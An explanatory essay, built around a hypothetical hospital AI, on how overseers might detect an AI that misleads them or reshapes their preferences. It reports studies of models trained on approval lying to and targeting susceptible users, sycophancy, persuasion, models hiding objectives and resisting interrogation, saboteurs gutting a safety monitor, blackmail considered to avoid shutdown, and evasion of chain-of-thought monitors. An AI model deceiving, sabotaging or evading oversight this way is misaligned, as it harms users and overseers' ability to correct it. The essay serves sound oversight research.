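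A lack of regret is much weaker evidence that approval was sound. The study could detect regret only if the user came back to the same conversation and expressed it. It found no cases in the December sample of an AI actually distorting someone's value judgements, but Sharma and colleagues warn against concluding that there were none, since people can lose themselves in a relationship for years before they notice. Signs that users had adopted false beliefs appeared in 0.048% of conversations, more often than signs of distorted actions, and most of these users expressed continued belief rather than regret.

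The hospital board is least likely to feel regret when it most needs to. A member who discovered the readmission figures in year three might have regretted approving the year-two report. By year ten, she no longer wants what the first board wanted, so discovering the same figures would give her no reason to regret the approval.

### Training a model on approval

The Claude study can't show that training on approval *causes* an AI to mislead people, because the users, the topics and the models all changed during the year. Williams, Carroll and colleagues had already tested this experimentally in *Targeted Manipulation and Deception Emerge When Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (2024). They started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model whose safety training made it behave well in most of their scenarios. In each round, it talked to users simulated by a language model. The researchers then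 trained it to produce more conversations like those with the best ratings and fewer like those with the worst.

Within a few rounds, the model learned harmful ways to please people. In one scenario, a couple want to book a restaurant table, but the booking system is down and only the AI can see the error message. Users gave poor ratings when the model admitted the problem, so it learned to tell them they had a table. In another, a chef who has given up heroin asks his AI therapist whether he could take a little before a food critic visits, and the trained model tells him it's a great idea.

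At first, all the simulated therapy users rewarded such answers. When the researchers changed the simulation so that only 2% did, the model learned to encourage harmful behaviour in those users while still giving sensible advice to everyone else. It identified these users from notes about their character. In one pair of examples, a restaurant owner called Mateo admits that he shouts at his staff and his wife. When the notes describe him as receptive to feedback, the model offers to help him find the causes of his anger. When they describe him as thinking the chatbot is infallible, it tells him that his wife needs to be more submissive.

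Overseers could easily miss this. If they read fifty of the therapy conversations at random, they would have about a 36% chance of seeing none with a susceptible user. Standard tests for sycophancy and toxicity didn't help either, because the model that targeted 2% of users scored about the same as the original one.

Two remedies had mixed results. Adding ordinary safety examples to the training data barely reduced the harmful advice, even when they made up three quarters of the data, but it improved the model's scores on the standard tests. Using another AI to remove harmful conversations from the training data often worked better. In the booking scenario, though, the model stopped lying and started discouraging people from booking. For example, when it couldn't retrieve a film festival's details, it suggested that reading subtitles for several films might be tiring.

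Susceptibility is harder to detect in real users than in these simulated ones. The researchers had asked for notes that implied a user was gullible or dependent on the chatbot, and a language model decided how that user would rate each answer. The experiment shows that rewarding approval can teach a small model to single out susceptible people, but not how often commercial training does so.

In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) used reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) to train models to answer questions about long passages and to write programs, with rewards meant to imitate human judgement. The researchers then gave 35 readers three minutes to check each answer, and ten students ten minutes to check each program.

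Training raised the programs' approval rate among human evaluators by 14.3 percentage points but hardly made the programs more likely to be correct. With one version of the reward for the reading task, evaluators accepted 46.7% of wrong answers before training and 70.2% afterwards. The model trained on the reading task had learned to select or invent evidence for its answers. The model trained to write programs produced code that passed the evaluators' simple tests but was still partly wrong.

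This experiment is now much weaker evidence than it first appeared. Chandna, Fluri and Carroll checked its code in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* and reported major bugs that made the training unrealistic and very easy to exploit. They corrected the problems in one of the experiments and found no evidence for the original claims. They don't dispute that training on human feedback creates an incentive to mislead people, and Carroll had helped lead the study with simulated users. But the rise to 70.2% can't be taken as the effect of normal training. At most, it suggests that people in a hurry will accept many wrong answers from a model that has learned to make them convincing.

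### Sycophancy over several weeks

Sycophancy is an AI's tendency to agree with users or flatter them when it shouldn't. Recent studies give better evidence of how real people respond to it. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (2026) describes research in which AIs endorsed users' actions more often than people did, even when those actions were unsafe or unethical. According to *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* (2026), users in earlier experiments rated sycophantic answers more highly and were more eager to use the AI again. They also trusted sycophantic models more and thought them less biased, perhaps because an AI that shares your opinions seems impartial.

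It is hard to say which models are the most sycophantic. *Social sycophancy differs across access modes of large language models* (2026) reports that two tests ranked the same models in opposite orders. Google's Gemini was the most sycophantic on a test that mostly measures agreement about facts, and the least sycophantic on one that measures flattery of a user's self-image. Agreement isn't always a fault, since the user may be right. Sycophancy is clearest when two people describe the same quarrel from opposite sides and the AI supports both.

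In *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying*, Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 1,364 American adults to a sycophantic AI, a neutral one, one that challenged their views, or no AI. Those with an AI talked to it twelve times in three weeks, about subjects such as ending a friendship or neglecting sleep. All three AIs used GPT-4o.

Compared with the neutral group, people with the sycophantic AI felt more understood by it, found the conversations more helpful and were more inclined to follow its advice. They didn't become more open to being wrong or feel better understood by other people. They were slightly less satisfied with their real social lives (5.51 out of 7, compared with 5.70 in the neutral group), although they spent about as much time with others. By the end, they were nearly as likely to seek personal advice from the AI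 as from close friends and family.

In a separate experiment, 500 people tried all three AIs without knowing which was which, and 54.6% said they would most like to continue talking to the sycophantic one. These people tended to say that it understood them best, while those who chose the challenging AI more often said that it gave the most objective advice. Some people evidently recognise and want frankness, but if everyone chose their own AI, a majority would choose the sycophantic one.

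The effects over three weeks were small and self-reported. The researchers had also instructed the AI to be sycophantic and picked topics where uncritical support could do harm, so ordinary use might have less effect. Still, participants became less satisfied with their friends and family while remaining pleased with the AI, so the AI's ratings alone would not have revealed the problem. A hospital board could similarly grow tired of its surgeons because they argue more than the AI does.

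### How persuasive AI is, and for how long

Flattery mostly tells people what they want to hear, but to get a hospital board to favour throughput, an AI would have to change some members' minds. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, compared AIs with human persuaders in 18,978 text conversations involving 6,923 people. In the first three of their four experiments, people rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, discussed it with an AI or a human who argued for it, and then rated their agreement again.

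The AIs changed opinions more than every group of humans did. They beat ordinary members of the public by 8.2 points and professional canvassers by 5.9. They also beat 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions, by 4.6 points, even though the debaters had chosen the issues and prepared in advance. Debaters who then practised against the AI and studied what it would have said narrowed the gap but didn't close it.

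The AIs' main advantage seems to have been the amount of information they provided, about 37 checkable claims per conversation. When the researchers limited them to the length and pace of the debaters' messages, the AIs made about 12 claims and did no better than the coached debaters. A hospital board might therefore reduce its AI's influence by limiting the annual report to one page, though the AI would still choose what to include.

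People were poor judges of whether the claims were true. Their sense that the other side had lied was almost unrelated to how many of its claims were false (a correlation of 0.05). Their feeling of having learned a lot was as strongly associated with false claims as with true ones. A person can therefore sincerely rate a conversation as informative even when many of the claims in it were false.

In the fourth experiment, people could give some of a £1 bonus to Save the Children after talking to an AI or to canvassers from a fundraising firm. Compared with a conversation on another subject, the AI raised the average donation by about 21p and the canvassers by about 7p.

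These effects mostly faded. In September 2026, the researchers surveyed 2,782 people from the first three experiments again, usually about ten months after the conversation. Among them, the AIs' effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable. The AI had no detectable effect on a new donation decision four and a half months later. The researchers registered the main experiments in advance but not this follow-up, though it is still good evidence that a single conversation rarely changes someone permanently.

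If a board spoke to its AI only once a year, most of the effect would probably fade before the next meeting. But the hospital AI writes reports and answers questions all year, and the board gets much of its information about the hospitals from it. Hackenburg and colleagues leave open whether repeated conversations would sustain or strengthen the effect. Their participants were also paid strangers with little at stake, and a board might argue harder about its own hospitals.

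### From brief approval to permanent satisfaction

These studies give the board a reason to be more suspicious of an AI if its developers trained it mainly to win approval. They don't show that any AI has a lasting plan to keep people content. The model that lied about restaurant bookings learned from conversations of one or two exchanges. The sycophantic chatbot was told to agree with people and had no memory of earlier conversations, and the persuasive AIs were told to persuade. The Claude study looked at each conversation separately, so it couldn't have found a plan that spanned several.

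AI systems might keep people content for years without planning to. If developers keep rewarding agreement, training may make each new model agreeable, just as the report-writing program puts waiting times first because people voted for similar reports. Whether that counts as manipulation depends on the definition, but users could end up as badly informed as if the AI had planned it.

An AI with no plan does little to prevent its users from being disappointed later. The couple with the imaginary booking will find out when they reach the restaurant, and the people who regretted their messages were already dissatisfied when the researchers counted them. To keep overseers satisfied indefinitely, an AI would have to foresee and prevent such disappointments, or cause only harm that nobody traced back to it. The Claude users who went on believing in conspiracies come closest to this, but the study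 followed each of them only to the end of one conversation, and some may have changed their minds afterwards.

To study lasting satisfaction directly, researchers would have to follow the same people and the same AI for years. They would also need to record what those people wanted before they first used the AI, which nobody can do for a board member who grew up with its reports.

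## Evidence that could tell the two AIs apart

To find out which AI it has, a hospital board needs evidence that would probably differ between the two cases. It could examine the AI's knowledge of the hospitals, the AI's internal workings, or the opinions of people the AI has never influenced. The manipulator misled the board in year two and had changed the board's preferences by year ten, so evidence that would help in one of those years might be useless in the other.

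### The diamond and the camera

To slant a report well, an AI has to know which facts would worry its readers. The second hospital AI must therefore represent the readmission problem somewhere in its calculations, even though it steers the board away from the problem in its reports. A model's latent knowledge is what it represents internally but doesn't report. In *Eliciting latent knowledge*, a report for the Alignment Research Center (ARC), Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021) asked how to train a model to reveal this knowledge.

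Their example is the SmartVault, a building that guards a diamond. It has a camera and a great many moving parts that people don't know how to operate, so an AI operates them:

1. A predictor takes the camera footage so far and a possible sequence of actions, and predicts what the camera will show next.
2. People judge whether the predicted footage looks good, and a program learns to imitate their judgements.
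3. The AI searches through many sequences of actions and carries out one whose predicted footage gets a high score.

The search may find a sequence of actions that nobody can understand but that ends with a picture of the diamond on its pedestal. The AI might stop a thief, swap the diamond for a fake, or tamper with the camera so that the picture never changes. All of these plans get the same score because the footage looks the same. The AI is only searching for footage that people like, so it needn't intend to deceive anyone.

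To predict footage from a tampered camera, though, the predictor must have worked out that the camera would stop showing the room. Christiano and colleagues suggest adding a reporter, a part of the network that reads the predictor's calculations and answers questions such as "Is the diamond still on the pedestal?" Developers don't know the answers in hard cases, so they would have to train the reporter on easy ones, in which a weak AI runs the vault and people can see what happened, and hope that it also answers honestly in the hard ones.

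### Two reporters with the same score

This training could produce two different kinds of reporter. A direct translator finds where the predictor represents the diamond's location and puts that into words. A human simulator works out what a person watching the predicted footage would believe and reports that.

| What happens | What a viewer would believe | Direct translator: is the diamond there? | Human simulator: is the diamond there? |
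|---|---|---|---|
| The thief fails | The diamond is there | Yes | Yes |
| The thief takes the diamond in full view | The diamond is gone | No | No |
| The thief takes it while a tampered camera shows it in place | The diamond is there | No | Yes |

The training data contain only cases like the first two, in which viewers are right. Both reporters give the same answers there, so the data give no reason to prefer either. Labeling mistakes favor the simulator. If people mislabel ten cases out of a thousand, an honest translator agrees with 990 labels, while a perfect simulator agrees with all thousand because it copies the mistakes.

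A reporter for the hospital AI could go wrong in the same way. If the developers trained it on questions the board had answered, it might learn to predict the board's opinions. When the members asked in year two whether discharged patients were doing fine, it would repeat their false belief, and they would probably take this as confirmation.

Developers can improve the data by having one person fool another. Suppose the camera's software has a hundred weaknesses. An operator exploits the ninth and labels the footage truthfully, while a viewer checks three others and notices nothing. A reporter that simulates this viewer gets the answer wrong, but one that simulates a viewer patient enough to check all hundred gets it right. The second reporter would still miss a trick that no human could understand.

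ARC treats this kind of research as a game in which one player proposes a method and the other looks for a case where it fails. The case only has to be possible, not likely. ARC's counterexamples therefore show that a method isn't guaranteed to work, but it might still work well in practice.

### A camera that the AI doesn't know about

One proposal is to hide a second camera and leave its footage out of what the AI learns to predict. If the AI tampers with the first camera but not the second, their footage won't match. People could also look at the footage from both before labelling the training cases, so that fewer tricks fool them.

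A human simulator might adapt to this by predicting what every sensor would show and what a person would conclude from all of them. It could learn about the second camera by noticing it or working out where its owners usually put cameras. Some tampering might even defeat every sensor. In an extreme case, tiny machines could replace everything in the room with copies that pass any test people think of.

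A hidden camera is still a useful check as long as the developers keep it separate from training. If they adjust the AI until the camera stops showing anything wrong, they may end up with an AI that fools both cameras. Christiano and colleagues favour having many independent sensors but don't want to rely on them, because a sufficiently sophisticated plan could defeat them all, and because it seems dangerous to need ever more sensors to protect a diamond from the AI guarding it.

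A researcher could serve as the hospital board's hidden camera by telephoning 200 discharged patients, chosen at random from paper records. If 30 of them had been readmitted, the true readmission rate would probably be between 10% and 20%. A board that believed the rate was 5% would then know that its understanding of the hospital was wrong in some way. By year ten, the same result would only confirm figures the board no longer cared about.

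### A penalty on the reporter

Developers could also penalise complexity when training the reporter. This should favour a translator over the unwanted human simulator, because a translator needs only a mapping from the predictor's concepts to ours, while a human simulator has to contain a model of how people think.

The counterexample is a predictor whose concepts are very unlike ours. Suppose the human simulator has a complexity of 50, and the translator has a complexity of 5 for each level of detail between the predictor's concepts and everyday ones. With four levels, the translator's complexity is 20, so it is favored over the simulator. If a more powerful predictor has twelve levels, the translator's complexity rises to 60 and the simulator is favored, since its complexity is still 50 because people haven't become more complicated. Christiano and colleagues illustrate this with a predictor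 that represents the world as atoms or fields when we want to know how many people are in a room, though they concede that the example isn't very realistic.

They think a penalty on computing time is more promising. A translator can reuse most of the work the predictor has already done to figure out what happened, while a simulator has to reason through a human's beliefs. But that reasoning may be quick if the training cases are easy, and nobody has described a set that is certain to be hard enough.

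A cleverer penalty applies to reporters that wait for the predicted footage. A translator can answer as soon as the predictor has worked out that the thief takes the diamond, whereas a simulator has to wait until the predictor has worked out what the viewer will see. This penalty fails if the thief first makes the camera show a safe diamond forever, and only then decides whether to steal it. What people will believe is then settled before the theft is, so a reporter that has learned to answer as early as possible can say that the diamond is safe. The hospital case is similar, because by year ten an observer could predict the board's approval without knowing anything about that year's patients.

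The Alignment Research Center (ARC) offered prizes for better ideas in the two months after the report. According to its *ELK prize results*, ARC received 197 proposals and gave 32 prizes, for ideas that survived all the counterexamples it had listed so far. It then found new counterexamples to the main families of winning ideas. One winner noticed that a simulator's answers change abruptly. If a thief puts a false screen in front of the camera a little faster each time, at some speed viewers stop noticing, and the simulator's answer flips from "gone" to "safe" although almost nothing in the room has changed. Developers could penalise such jumps, but an honest translator's answers might jump too. The predictor might store its knowledge in something like sentences, where adding the word "not" barely changes the model's internal state but describes a very different situation.

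### What honest answers would leave open

ARC limits the problem to questions of fact, such as where the diamond is, and leaves out questions about what an AI is trying to do. An honest reporter would therefore detect false beliefs. With one, the board would have learned in year two that many discharged patients were coming back. An honest reporter would also make other methods more reliable, including Christiano's test of asking an AI what it is trying to achieve, which assumes that lies will eventually be discovered.

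Changed preferences are harder to assess. In year ten, the board could ask whether it would have wanted more aftercare if readmissions had been on the first page all along. If the honest answer is yes, the members learn that the reports changed what they want. They still have to decide whether that change was legitimate, for instance by asking whether the first board would have endorsed it beforehand. Training a reporter on questions about what would have happened is also harder, because nobody can check the answers directly.

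Christiano and colleagues argue that honest answers to narrow questions may be enough to use an AI safely. Their claim is most plausible if people have the answers from the beginning, when they can still act on them. For example, a board that had known the readmission rate every year might never have come to want throughput.

### The auditing game

Investigators can also look for signs of a model's goal. Testing how well they do this requires a model whose goal someone already knows. In 2025, Marks and colleagues at Anthropic built one and had four human teams investigate it, in what they called an auditing game.

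The model's hidden objective was to get high scores from reward models, the programs that rate a chatbot's answers during training. Its makers had trained it on invented documents about these programs' supposed quirks, such as scoring recipes higher when they include chocolate. It learned to exploit these quirks and to conceal that it was doing so. The game compared black-box access, which lets investigators question a model and read its answers, with white-box access, which also lets them examine its internal workings. Anthropic later used methods from the game to audit the models it releases.

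Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues (2025), in *Open Source Replication of the Auditing Game Model Organism*, built a similar model from Llama 3.3 70B. The model also showed five of the quirks that they had left out of the later training, which suggests that it had learned a general objective and not just a list of habits. After they trained it in a final stage to resist interrogation, it rarely revealed the objective, even when the automated interrogator had been given the objective and was trying to get a confession.

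In the original game, one of the better black-box tricks was to have the model write the user's side of a conversation, where it had less practice at hiding things. This revealed something about the quirks in 1.2% of samples. Asking the model to continue a third-person description of "the assistant" revealed something in 11.4%. Even the lower rate is useful, since an auditor who took 300 samples would have about a 97% chance of seeing at least one revealing answer, though she would have to recognise it. Both tricks almost always failed on the replicated model.

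Sheshadri and colleagues then looked inside the model with a sparse autoencoder, which separates a model's internal activity into many features. One feature was active when the model recommended films for no reason or added needless decimal places, and also when it read documents describing such quirks. But the same feature also responded to chemistry and other technical subjects. The researchers, who knew what the model was hiding, weren't sure the feature would have helped an auditor who didn't.

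Models that don't hide their sabotage are easier to catch. Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026), in *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*, trained three models to sabotage Anthropic's work and mixed them with two harmless ones. One saboteur, asked to repair a crashing safety monitor, emptied the monitor's lists of warning signs. An automated agent produced about 2,100 test conversations, and a human auditor had two hours to classify the models. He classified all five correctly, which had a 1 in 32 chance of happening by random guessing.

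Working alone, the agent clearly exposed only one of the three. It usually flagged the incriminating conversations, but its overall summary omitted them and they barely affected the average scores, because all five models behaved oddly fairly often. The human auditor found them by reading the worst conversations himself. A hospital board that reads only summaries could miss a manipulator for the same reason, even if nobody meant the summaries to hide anything.

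Planted goals also let auditors measure their own accuracy, and *AuditBench* (2026) extends the idea to 56 models with 14 kinds of hidden behaviour. If an audit found the hidden goal in 80% of manipulators and wrongly reported a hidden goal in 5% of aligned AIs, a clean audit would multiply the odds of alignment by 0.95 / 0.20, or 4.75, whereas further clean years would hardly change the odds. But this assumes that accidental goals are as easy to find as planted ones, and they may well be harder.

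### Words that a model doesn't say

Gurnee and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, developed a more direct way to look inside, which they call the Jacobian lens. A language model processes text in layers, and each layer holds a long list of numbers, *h*. Small changes to these numbers alter the numbers in the final layer, which determine the words that the model produces. The lens averages the rates of change over many positions in a thousand texts:

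J = average of ∂*h*<sub>final</sub> / ∂*h*<sub>layer</sub>.

Multiplying a layer's numbers by J and converting the result into words, as the model does at its last step, gives a ranked list of words the model is disposed to produce now or later, though it may never produce them. Because J is an average, the list reflects what the model is generally disposed to talk about, rather than what happens to affect its next word in one conversation.

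The researchers tried the lens on the model from the auditing game, which has a hidden objective. The words "reward" and "bias" appeared high on the lens's list even when the model was asked to multiply 17 by 23. They never appeared for a comparison model without the objective. An older lens, which doesn't correct for differences between layers, showed neither word for the model with the hidden objective, so that model looked ordinary.

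They also used the lens to study a test in which Claude Sonnet 4.5 works as an email assistant and learns that an executive who plans to shut it down is having an affair. Before Claude wrote anything, the lens showed "leverage" and "blackmail", but also "fake" and "fictional". Claude attempted blackmail in none of 180 runs. When the researchers suppressed the internal patterns for words like "fake" and "scenario", it attempted blackmail in 13 runs, or 7%. In most of the other runs it still refused, often on ethical grounds, so its good behaviour didn't depend entirely on recognising the test.

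This is encouraging for anyone who worries that an AI behaves well only when it detects an evaluation. A purely behavioural test can't rule that out. Santos-Grueiro argues that verifying alignment would require information beyond a model's inputs and outputs. Suppressing a model's awareness of the test is one way to get such information, though this may also disturb other things.

### From a representation to a motive

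A word found inside a model doesn't show what the model's goal is. In the experiments with Claude models, "fake" appeared when a model recognised a staged test, when it read search results that somebody had fabricated, and when it was about to fabricate a software bug itself. An auditor who saw only the word couldn't tell whether the model was fabricating something or had noticed somebody else's fabrication. Similarly, an aligned hospital AI might well have "manipulation" on its list because it was checking its own report for slant.

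A model can also represent something because it has read about it. Gurnee and colleagues examined a model that cheated on coding tasks, and the lens showed "fraud" and "secretly" when the model was asked for an ordinary credit-card checker. The same words appeared earlier in training, after the model had been trained on documents about cheating but before it had been trained with rewards on any coding tasks. The documents alone may have made the model inclined to cheat, or they may only have led it to represent the idea of cheating.

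Experimenters can test whether a pattern affects what a model does. In an example from Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026), Claude has to give the number of legs on the animal that spins webs. The word "spider" appears in the lens partway through. When the researchers replace that pattern with the one for "ant", Claude answers six instead of eight. This shows that the pattern is part of the reasoning and not merely a record of it, but it doesn't show that the pattern represents something Claude wants.

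To show that a pattern represents a motive, auditors would need to link it to a range of choices. Suppose they think a pattern in the hospital AI represents throughput as a goal. They could predict in writing that weakening it will move readmissions towards the first page, delay discharges, and change which wards the AI suggests the board visit. Weakening a random pattern of the same strength should do none of this. If the AI instead discharged patients sooner, the pattern might represent throughput as something to avoid. The auditors should also test the procedure on models in which their colleagues have planted goals, to find out how often it gives the wrong answer.

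With such a link, evidence from a model's internals could reveal a plan to mislead people or to change what they want. It couldn't reveal influence that was unplanned. The report-writing program puts waiting times first out of something like habit, and a sincere adviser with a bias has no hidden aim. The evidence also wouldn't show whether the plan had worked, since the board might have come to prefer short waits for its own reasons.

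Habitual behaviour is a particular problem for the Jacobian lens. The patterns it detects make up less than a tenth of a model's internal activity. When researchers replaced the pattern for "Spanish" with the one for "French", Claude named the wrong language but kept writing fluent Spanish, which it does automatically. Gurnee and colleagues warn that a well-practised kind of misbehaviour might become automatic too. An AI rewarded often enough for slanted reports might slant them without the lens showing any suspicious words, so a clean reading is weaker evidence than a worrying one.

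### Written reasoning

Many models write out their reasoning before they answer, and this chain of thought is much easier to read than a list of internal numbers. One of the saboteurs that Treutlein and colleagues trained wrote, "my actual hidden goal is to sabotage Anthropic". A hospital AI that planned its reports in writing might mention that the board would be happier without the readmission figures.

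This evidence may be getting weaker. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reports that the reasoning of GPT-6 Astra, released on 3 September 2026, is harder to monitor than that of GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra has more control over what it writes in its chain of thought and is less likely to include anything incriminating. In some tests it deliberately did badly without the monitors noticing, and it sometimes evaded them when asked to carry out sabotage. OpenAI found no sign that it hides messages in innocent-looking text.

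These results come largely from tests in which OpenAI told the model to evade its monitors, so they show Astra's abilities rather than its tendencies. Astra is better aligned than Sol by OpenAI's own evaluations. In a simulation of more than 54,000 coding tasks, it received about half as many flags for serious misbehaviour as Sol.

A fall in the number of flags is evidence of better behaviour only if the flagging system still catches the same share of misbehaviour. If it caught 80% of one model's misbehaviour and 40% of the next model's, flags would halve even if both models behaved equally badly. There is no particular reason to think this happened with Astra, which also did better on separate tests of whether it stays within its authority. But a company that relied on flags alone couldn't rule it out, and OpenAI itself concludes that auditors need methods beyond reading the chain of thought.

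Future model designs could make the problem worse. Fortune's *Reports OpenAI's Astra model uses a new, more efficient AI architecture* (2026) describes concern about looped transformers, which pass information through the same layers repeatedly and so can do more of their reasoning without writing it down. Several safety experts were less worried about Astra than about other companies taking the technique further, until nobody could read a model's reasoning at all. Daniel Kokotajlo, who used to work on governance at OpenAI, urged the company to lead efforts towards an industry-wide standard.

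### Judges whom the AI hasn't influenced

This evidence doesn't help much if the board judges it by ideas it got from the AI. An auditor might prove that the AI aimed at throughput from the start, and the year-ten board might approve of that aim. Someone else has to judge the evidence, and there are several places to look for such a judge.

Doctors from a country with a different AI, or with none, are the obvious people to ask. They could read the hospital records and say what they would change. They can detect false beliefs by comparing the records with what the board thinks, and changed preferences by comparing their own priorities with the board's. But they may disagree with the board for reasons unrelated to the AI, because they come from a richer country or know nothing about local families.

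People who start reading the AI's reports later make a closer comparison. The board could choose its new members two years early and keep them away from the reports until they take their seats. In the meantime they would learn about the hospitals from wards, patients and raw figures. If the AI is honest, these members would go two years without a good source of information. They would also have to avoid colleagues and newspapers that repeat what the AI says.

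The AI can't change the board's own earlier standards if somebody keeps a copy out of its reach. General statements aren't enough, because a board that wrote "patients should receive excellent care" in its first year could read this in its tenth as a call for shorter waits. The first-year board would do better to rank twenty imaginary hospitals, described in numbers, and give its reasons. The year-ten board could then rank the same twenty before looking at the old answers. If a hospital with short waits and many readmissions had risen from fifteenth place to second, the members would at least know that their standards had changed.

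### A comparison of two groups

Old standards show that a change took place, but not what caused it. For that, the board needs two similar groups of people, only one of which reads what the AI writes. It could run the comparison as follows:

1. Recruit 400 adults who have never read the AI's reports. Test what they know about the hospitals, and ask how they would divide each spare £100 between shorter waits and aftercare.
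2. At random, give half of them the AI's reports for a year. Give the other half reports that independent auditors have written from the same records.
3. Test everyone again.
4. Show both groups the complete records and test them a third time.

The AI's reports should be old ones, written before anybody planned the comparison, so that the AI can't adapt them. The results might look like these invented ones:

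| | Readers of the AI's reports | Readers of the auditors' reports |
|---|---|---|
| Knew the rough readmission rate after a year | 20% | 70% |
| Gave to aftercare at the start | £50 | £50 |
| Gave to aftercare after a year | £30 | £48 |
| Gave to aftercare after seeing the records | £42 | £48 |

After a year the gap is £18. It shrinks to £6 when people see the records, so most of it came from false or missing beliefs. The remaining £6 might be a change in what the first group wants. If individual answers typically vary by about £25 either way, each gap is uncertain by about £5, so the £18 is clearly real but the £6 is only just distinguishable from chance. With ten people in each group, the uncertainty would be about £22, more than the whole gap, which is why the board can't run the test on itself.

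Because readers were assigned their reports at random, a clear gap shows that the choice of reports made the difference, but not that the AI manipulated anybody. The auditors might be the biased ones. An honest AI might also have convinced its readers, correctly, that the country's aftercare clinics do little good, which would be a good reason to spend less on aftercare. A change of mind that comes from honest learning should persist after readers check the records, so the last £6 could be the result of either a good argument or a bad influence.

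To separate these, the board could present the first group's reasons to the second group, along with the best replies. It should have somebody check the factual claims, since people are poor at noticing when a persuasive AI gets its facts wrong. If the auditors' readers also cut their aftercare spending to about £42, the reasons seem to explain the cut. If they are unmoved, and the first group can say only that short waits now feel more important, habituation is the likelier explanation. This test won't always separate the two, because people can have good reasons that they explain badly.

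Finding no gap would be mildly reassuring, because it would help rule out an AI whose reports mislead or reshape their readers within a year. It would do less to rule out an AI that works slowly or persuades people in conversation, and nothing to rule out the schemer, whose reports are honest. Both groups might also have picked up the AI's standards from schools, doctors and the evening news before the test began. They would then agree because the AI had already influenced them both.

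### When no uninfluenced judge is left

This last problem grows with time. After forty years, almost everyone in the country may have grown up with the AI's idea of a good hospital. The board could still detect false beliefs, because the number of patients who come back doesn't depend on anybody's values and an outsider could count them. But to check whether the AI had shaped people's preferences, the board would need a comparison group that hadn't been exposed to its influence. It couldn't find one in the country, and it couldn't reasonably create one by keeping children away from hospitals and newspapers.

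Other countries could supply independent judges for a while, but not if they use copies of the same AI or a different AI trained on its reports. An AI model made before the hospital AI began its work could judge in place of the people of that time. But it would need careful auditing too, and it might predict those people's first answers to a question without predicting what they would have concluded after thinking about it.

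A board that expects this can keep some judges in reserve. Each year it could bring in new members whose exposure to the AI has been delayed. It could also store its early rankings, the reasons for them and the original hospital records where the AI can't edit them. It has to start early, while it can still find people to consult and still sees a reason to consult them.

Even a perfect archive can't show by itself whether the board's values have improved or worsened. If the board opens it in year forty and finds that its predecessors cared far more about aftercare, the early members might have been wiser, or they might not have known things that everybody has since learned. The later members can test the old reasons against the records, but only with the judgement they have now.
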